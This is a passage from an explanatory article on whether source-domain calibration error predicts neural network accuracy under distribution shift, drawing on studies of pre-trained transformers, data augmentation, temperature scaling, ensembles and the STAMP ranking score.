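The same pattern appears in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), an early study of language that compared four models on three tasks. DA and ESIM were small networks trained on the task without large-scale pre-training, while BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained transformers with 110 million weights each. Each task had a source dataset and a harder target. The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with SNLI as the source and the more varied MNLI as the target. The second was to recognise paraphrases, with questions from the website Quora as the source and tweets as the target. The third was to pick the most plausible continuation of a situation, with SWAG as the source and HellaSWAG, designed to be difficult for pre-trained models, as the target.

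On the sentence-pair task, the order by source ECE was almost the reverse of the order by target accuracy:

| Model | Source accuracy (SNLI) | Source ECE | Target accuracy (MNLI) | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.6% | 0.010 | 57.1% | 0.088 |
| ESIM | 88.3% | 0.013 | 60.9% | 0.128 |
| BERT | 90.0% | 0.025 | 73.5% | 0.070 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2% | 0.019 | 78.8% | 0.036 |

DA had the lowest source ECE and the lowest target accuracy, more than 21 points below RoBERTa. Rank correlations with target accuracy for all three tasks, with the sign of ECE flipped as before, are as follows:

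| Task | Source accuracy | Source ECE | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Quora to Twitter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Correlations over four models are crude, since swapping two adjacent models in a ranking changes them by 0.2. Still, source accuracy predicted the target ranking well on all three tasks, while source ECE predicted it perfectly on one and was badly wrong on another. The correlation for target ECE was positive on each task, as in the image studies. The two pre-trained models had higher target accuracy than the other two on every task, so most of the ranking depends on whether a model had large-scale pre-training, which is known without measuring ECE.

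There does not seem to be a large comparison of this kind for language models. The nearest recent equivalent is Delaunay's comparison of five models, in which source ECE had a rank correlation of −0.3 with accuracy on the shortcut test. Other work from 2026 compares ways of training or recalibrating one model. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) compares several calibration methods for Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on easy science questions and tested on harder science questions and two other question sets. *CALIBER* (2026) compares such methods for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems and tested on general questions. On SimpleQA, one of the CALIBER test sets, every method was right only about 5 per cent of the time, so a low ECE there means little.

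The few language-model results also cast doubt on calibration as a stable property of a model. In *Zuse* (2026), which presents three decision models for European languages, miscalibration depended far more on the task than on the language. The models' pooled ECE was low because overconfidence on some datasets cancelled underconfidence on others, and the average ECE within datasets was more than twice as large. Users therefore have to recalibrate such a model with data from each new task.

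## What augmentation and recalibration change

Published models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Experiments that change one choice while keeping the data and architecture fixed give cleaner evidence. Data augmentation changes the training images, and recalibration changes a network's outputs after training. Either can change source ECE substantially. Augmentation usually changes target accuracy too, but temperature scaling, a recalibration method, doesn't change the predicted classes, so accuracy stays the same on every domain.

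### RandAugment, AugMix and mixup

RandAugment randomly picks a few operations, such as rotation, shearing or contrast changes, from a fixed list and applies them all at the same strength, leaving the label unchanged. The altered images are harder to fit, so a network takes longer to reach near-certain predictions on its training set, which tends to limit its confidence.

AugMix runs several short random chains of such operations on one image, averages the results with random weights and blends the average with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for giving different probabilities to the original and its altered copies. *AugMix* (2019) introduced the method to improve both robustness and uncertainty estimates. The labels still give all the probability to one class, so AugMix does not directly teach a network to be less confident, but the penalty discourages confident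 guesses that a small alteration would change.

Mixup blends two training images and also blends their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. A picture that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, so a network that fits such labels can't be certain about mixed images. If $\lambda$ is uniform, the larger of the two label shares averages 0.75. Of the three methods, mixup lowers confidence most directly.

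Mixup often improves calibration. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) cites experiments in which mixup lowered calibration error on both source and shifted data. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), the benefit grows with model size and is clearest when a network has more parameters than training examples. Mixed labels counter the overconfidence that such networks develop after fitting every training label.

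Lowering confidence improves calibration only while a network is overconfident. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) describes how mixup and ensembling together can make predictions underconfident on the source domain, which raises source ECE. Both methods lower confidence. An ensemble does so because it averages the probabilities of several networks, which disagree on some images.

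The same combination did well on CIFAR images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths. Networks become more overconfident as the corruption gets stronger, so the lower confidence from mixup helped. Ensembles trained with mixup had lower error than ensembles without it and kept a low ECE. Anyone who chose between the two kinds of ensemble by source ECE could easily have rejected the more accurate one.

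The paper's remedy, CAMixup, adjusts the amount of mixup class by class. It had much lower source ECE than ordinary mixup ensembles, but its ECE on the corrupted target images was about as low as theirs.

### Augmentation in the 31,000 networks

Wenzel and colleagues averaged the results of RandAugment and AugMix and compared them with fine-tuning that used only the standard ImageNet preprocessing. They tested each difference with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. The published version of the paper gives these gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

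| Fine-tuning set | Source accuracy | p-value | Target accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +0.11 | 0.1 | +1.99 | 0.00002 |
| 100 images per class | −0.22 | 0.3 | +1.34 | 0.001 |
| 10 images per class | +2.10 | 0.0002 | +2.34 | 0.00002 |

Augmentation raised target accuracy significantly in every setting. With the full training set, target accuracy rose about 18 times as much as source accuracy, whose gain was not significant. Wenzel's team says that augmentation helps more when data are scarce. That holds with 10 images per class, but with 100 the target gain was smaller than with the full set. The largest gain, 6.63 points with the full set, was on artificially corrupted source images, which is not surprising because some of the augmentations resemble those corruptions.

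The effect on calibration is less clear. With the full training set, the same chart gives significant differences in ECE of 0.43 points on the source and 2.52 on the target. If positive numbers mean improvement, as they do for accuracy, augmentation also improved calibration, and much more on the target. But another version of the paper reports worse calibration with augmentation, so the study is weak evidence for either direction.

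The accuracy figures show that augmentation can raise target accuracy while leaving source accuracy almost unchanged. A second signal, such as ECE, could in principle detect this gain. But people who train networks know which ones they trained with augmentation, so they don't need ECE to identify them.

These figures are for augmentation during fine-tuning. Augmentation during pre-training may transfer differently, since newer ImageNet training recipes often did worse on the target domain in Naganuma and colleagues' comparison.

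### When a shift in level looks like a ranking

Augmentation can create a strong correlation between ECE and target accuracy even if ECE cannot rank networks that were trained alike. Suppose someone trains three plain networks and three with augmentation:

| Network | Source ECE | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Plain 2 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Plain 3 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Augmented 1 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
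| Augmented 2 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Augmented 3 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

In each group, the most accurate network has the middle ECE, and the other two tie on accuracy. The correlation within each group is exactly zero. Pooling the six networks gives a rank correlation of 0.79 between negated ECE and target accuracy, and a linear correlation of 0.96.

If augmentation had instead raised ECE to 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, with the same effect on accuracy, the rank correlation within each group would be unchanged, but the pooled one would be −0.79. Its sign depends only on whether augmentation raises or lowers ECE. Choosing the network with the lowest ECE would give a target accuracy of 0.68 in the original example but only 0.60 in this one, nine points below the best network.

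Adjusting for source accuracy may not solve the problem. If all six networks had the same source accuracy, the adjustment would not change their order by target accuracy, and the adjusted score would still be 0.79. The 31,000-network study is close to this case, since augmentation raised target accuracy but barely raised source accuracy. A reliable check is to compute the correlation separately for each training recipe and then average the results.

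Wenzel and colleagues analyze each pair of datasets separately, but pool all architectures, fine-tuning methods and augmentation policies within a pair. With the full training set, each correlation covers 72 networks with standard preprocessing and 144 with RandAugment or AugMix.

How much this matters depends on how large the gain from augmentation is relative to the other differences between networks. If target accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points within each group and augmentation adds 2 points, the difference between groups accounts for about 2.4 per cent of the variance. A signal that only identified the augmented networks would then have a correlation of about 0.16 with target accuracy.

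An effect this small can't explain the strong correlations of opposite sign on Terra Incognita and FMoW. Augmentation would have to affect accuracy far more on those tasks, but Wenzel's team saw no significant difference in its effect between tasks. Architecture and fine-tuning method are more likely causes, because they can change accuracy by much more.

### Recalibration on source data under shift

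Recalibration isolates the effect of calibration better than augmentation does, because most recalibration methods change the predicted probabilities without changing the predicted classes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of improving calibration under increasing shift. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling on source data was inadequate under shift, while ensembles did comparatively well. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that calibration in that study got worse even where accuracy was partly preserved.

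Temperature scaling fits a single constant, which can correct only the overconfidence present in the data used to fit it. Suppose a network has 92 per cent source accuracy and an average confidence of 0.97, which temperature scaling lowers to 0.92. On a target where accuracy drops to 70 per cent, average confidence may still be 0.86, and the source data contain no evidence that it should be lower.

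Ovadia's team also found that improvements in source calibration did not necessarily carry over to shifted data. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion because they compared architectures, whereas Ovadia's team compared calibration methods. They found that the architectures with the best source calibration also had the best target calibration. Ovadia's comparison is closer to the situation of someone choosing among versions of one architecture.

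Roschewitz and colleagues tested recalibration on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. They trained 240 classifiers from scratch, using six architectures and five losses on each task. They produced another 180 by fine-tuning four large pre-trained models on every task and a biomedical one on the four medical tasks. They then applied up to ten recalibration methods to the resulting 420 classifiers.

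The losses included standard cross-entropy and several designed to reduce overconfidence. Label smoothing spread 5 per cent of each label evenly over all classes, so on the Living17 animal dataset, which has 17 classes, the correct class had a label of 0.953 instead of 1. Entropy regularisation adds a reward for spreading probability over the classes, and focal loss gives less weight to examples on which the network is already confident.

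For networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest target ECE before recalibration on seven of the eight tasks. Neither technique was as consistent alone. The combination halved the target ECE of standard training on Living17 and on Entity30, another set of photographs whose target contains unfamiliar subtypes of the same classes.

Accuracy hardly differed across the five losses. Average target accuracy, balanced to weight every class equally, was between about 38 and 39 per cent on Living17 and about 38 per cent on Entity30. Halving target ECE therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy. Ranking these networks by calibration would mainly reflect the loss used, which had little effect on which network was most accurate.

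The most effective recalibration for single networks used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about a tenth as many as there were source images, and labelled each with equal probability for every class. These labels push the fitted temperature up, which makes every prediction less confident. Temperature scaling with these images was at least as good under shift as energy-based calibration, a more complicated method that sets a separate temperature for each image. When both methods used texture images, they did not differ significantly.

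On Living17, Entity30 and three medical tasks, calibration methods that did better on the target often did worse on the source. For example, suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.90 on the source and 0.70 on the target, and ordinary temperature scaling gives it average confidences of 0.90 and 0.85. If it is calibrated on the source and overconfident at every confidence level on the target, its ECEs are 0 and 0.15. Adding texture images might lower the average confidences to 0.84 and 0.77. The source ECE would then rise to 0.06 and the target ECE would fall to 0.07, although the network's predictions, and therefore its accuracies, would not change.

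### Ensembles and pre-trained models

Ensembles and large pre-trained models improved both accuracy and calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles from random groups of three networks, and these were better calibrated under shift than their members. Scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on the target than scaling the finished ensemble, but worse calibration on the source. This is probably because averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident on the source, so its confidence is closer to its accuracy when accuracy falls under shift. Adding texture images often made the ensembles' calibration worse, probably because it further reduced confidence that averaging had already lowered.

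Fine-tuning from large pre-trained models improved calibration and also raised target accuracy on Living17 from about 39 per cent to about 80. Pooling the fine-tuned networks with those trained from scratch would show the pattern of the invented example in real data, with large differences between the groups and little difference in accuracy between losses within each. Source accuracy also separates the groups, at about 76 per cent for training from scratch and 97 per cent for fine-tuning.

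### Fitting a temperature before ranking

Raw ECE depends heavily on the training recipe, so it seems sensible to temperature-scale every network on source data before ranking them. This would remove many false trends. If the plain and augmented networks differed in ECE only because they were overconfident to different degrees, scaling would bring all six ECEs close to zero and eliminate the pooled correlation of 0.79.

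Whether the remaining differences are informative is another matter. Two simple two-class networks, each of which has the same confidence in every prediction, illustrate the problem:

| Network | Source accuracy | Raw ECE | Raw NLL | Scaled ECE | Scaled NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.452 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Y | 0.88 | 0 | 0.367 | 0 | 0.367 |

Network X is more accurate than Y but badly overconfident, so Y has better raw ECE and raw NLL. After scaling, ECE no longer distinguishes the two networks, and NLL ranks them in the same order as source accuracy. This is an improvement for NLL, but it also makes NLL more similar to source accuracy, so NLL adds less information beyond accuracy. Real networks vary their confidence from image to image, so scaled NLL would still differ somewhat from accuracy.

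Limited evidence suggests that temperature scaling makes ECE a worse guide to which network is most accurate. Across the five fine-tuned versions of CLIP that Oh and colleagues compared, scaling lowered ECE's rank correlation with target accuracy from 0.9 to 0.4. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT families overlapped on plots of raw ECE against error but separated clearly after scaling. Scaling also made it clearer that larger models within a family tend to have higher ECE despite their lower error, so ECE is a poor guide for choosing a model size.

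A recent ranking method does scale the outputs first, though it uses neither ECE nor NLL. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare a network's probabilities for two images of the same class with its probabilities for two images of different classes. Their score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference, same class}}{\text{average squared difference, different classes}},$$

so it is high when outputs depend on the class and little else. Raw scores have different scales in different architectures, so they first fit a temperature for each model on 2,000 held-out ImageNet images. Across 27 ImageNet models, the score had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with accuracy on five shifted datasets, and 0.66 to 0.95 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. A temperature-scaled measure taken from source data can therefore add a good deal to source accuracy, at least among published models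 of different designs. These results all use scaled outputs, so they do not show how much the scaling contributed.

Mahbub and Biswas tested ECE on 44 chest X-ray models, with source images from one American collection and targets from four others. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how reliably a model gives higher scores to patients who have a disease. The rank correlation with target performance averaged 0.24 for source ECE, though it is unclear whether a positive value favours good or bad calibration. It averaged 0.73 for source performance and 0.72 for their own score, which is computed from pairs of X-rays of the same patient, so their score did no better than source performance on these data.

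Nobody seems to have tested directly, on a large pool of networks, whether source ECE or NLL predicts target accuracy better after temperature scaling than before it. The test would take little compute, because it needs only the stored outputs of already trained networks. Minderer and colleagues fitted each temperature on 20 per cent of the ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the rest, so that no temperature was evaluated on the images used to fit it.

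An analysis could compute raw and scaled ECE and NLL for each network and correlate each of the four with target accuracy, with and without adjusting for source accuracy. It would do this separately for each training recipe and pair of datasets. If scaled NLL correlated more strongly with target accuracy than raw NLL before the adjustment, but had a correlation near zero after it, scaling would mostly have turned NLL into a second measure of source accuracy.
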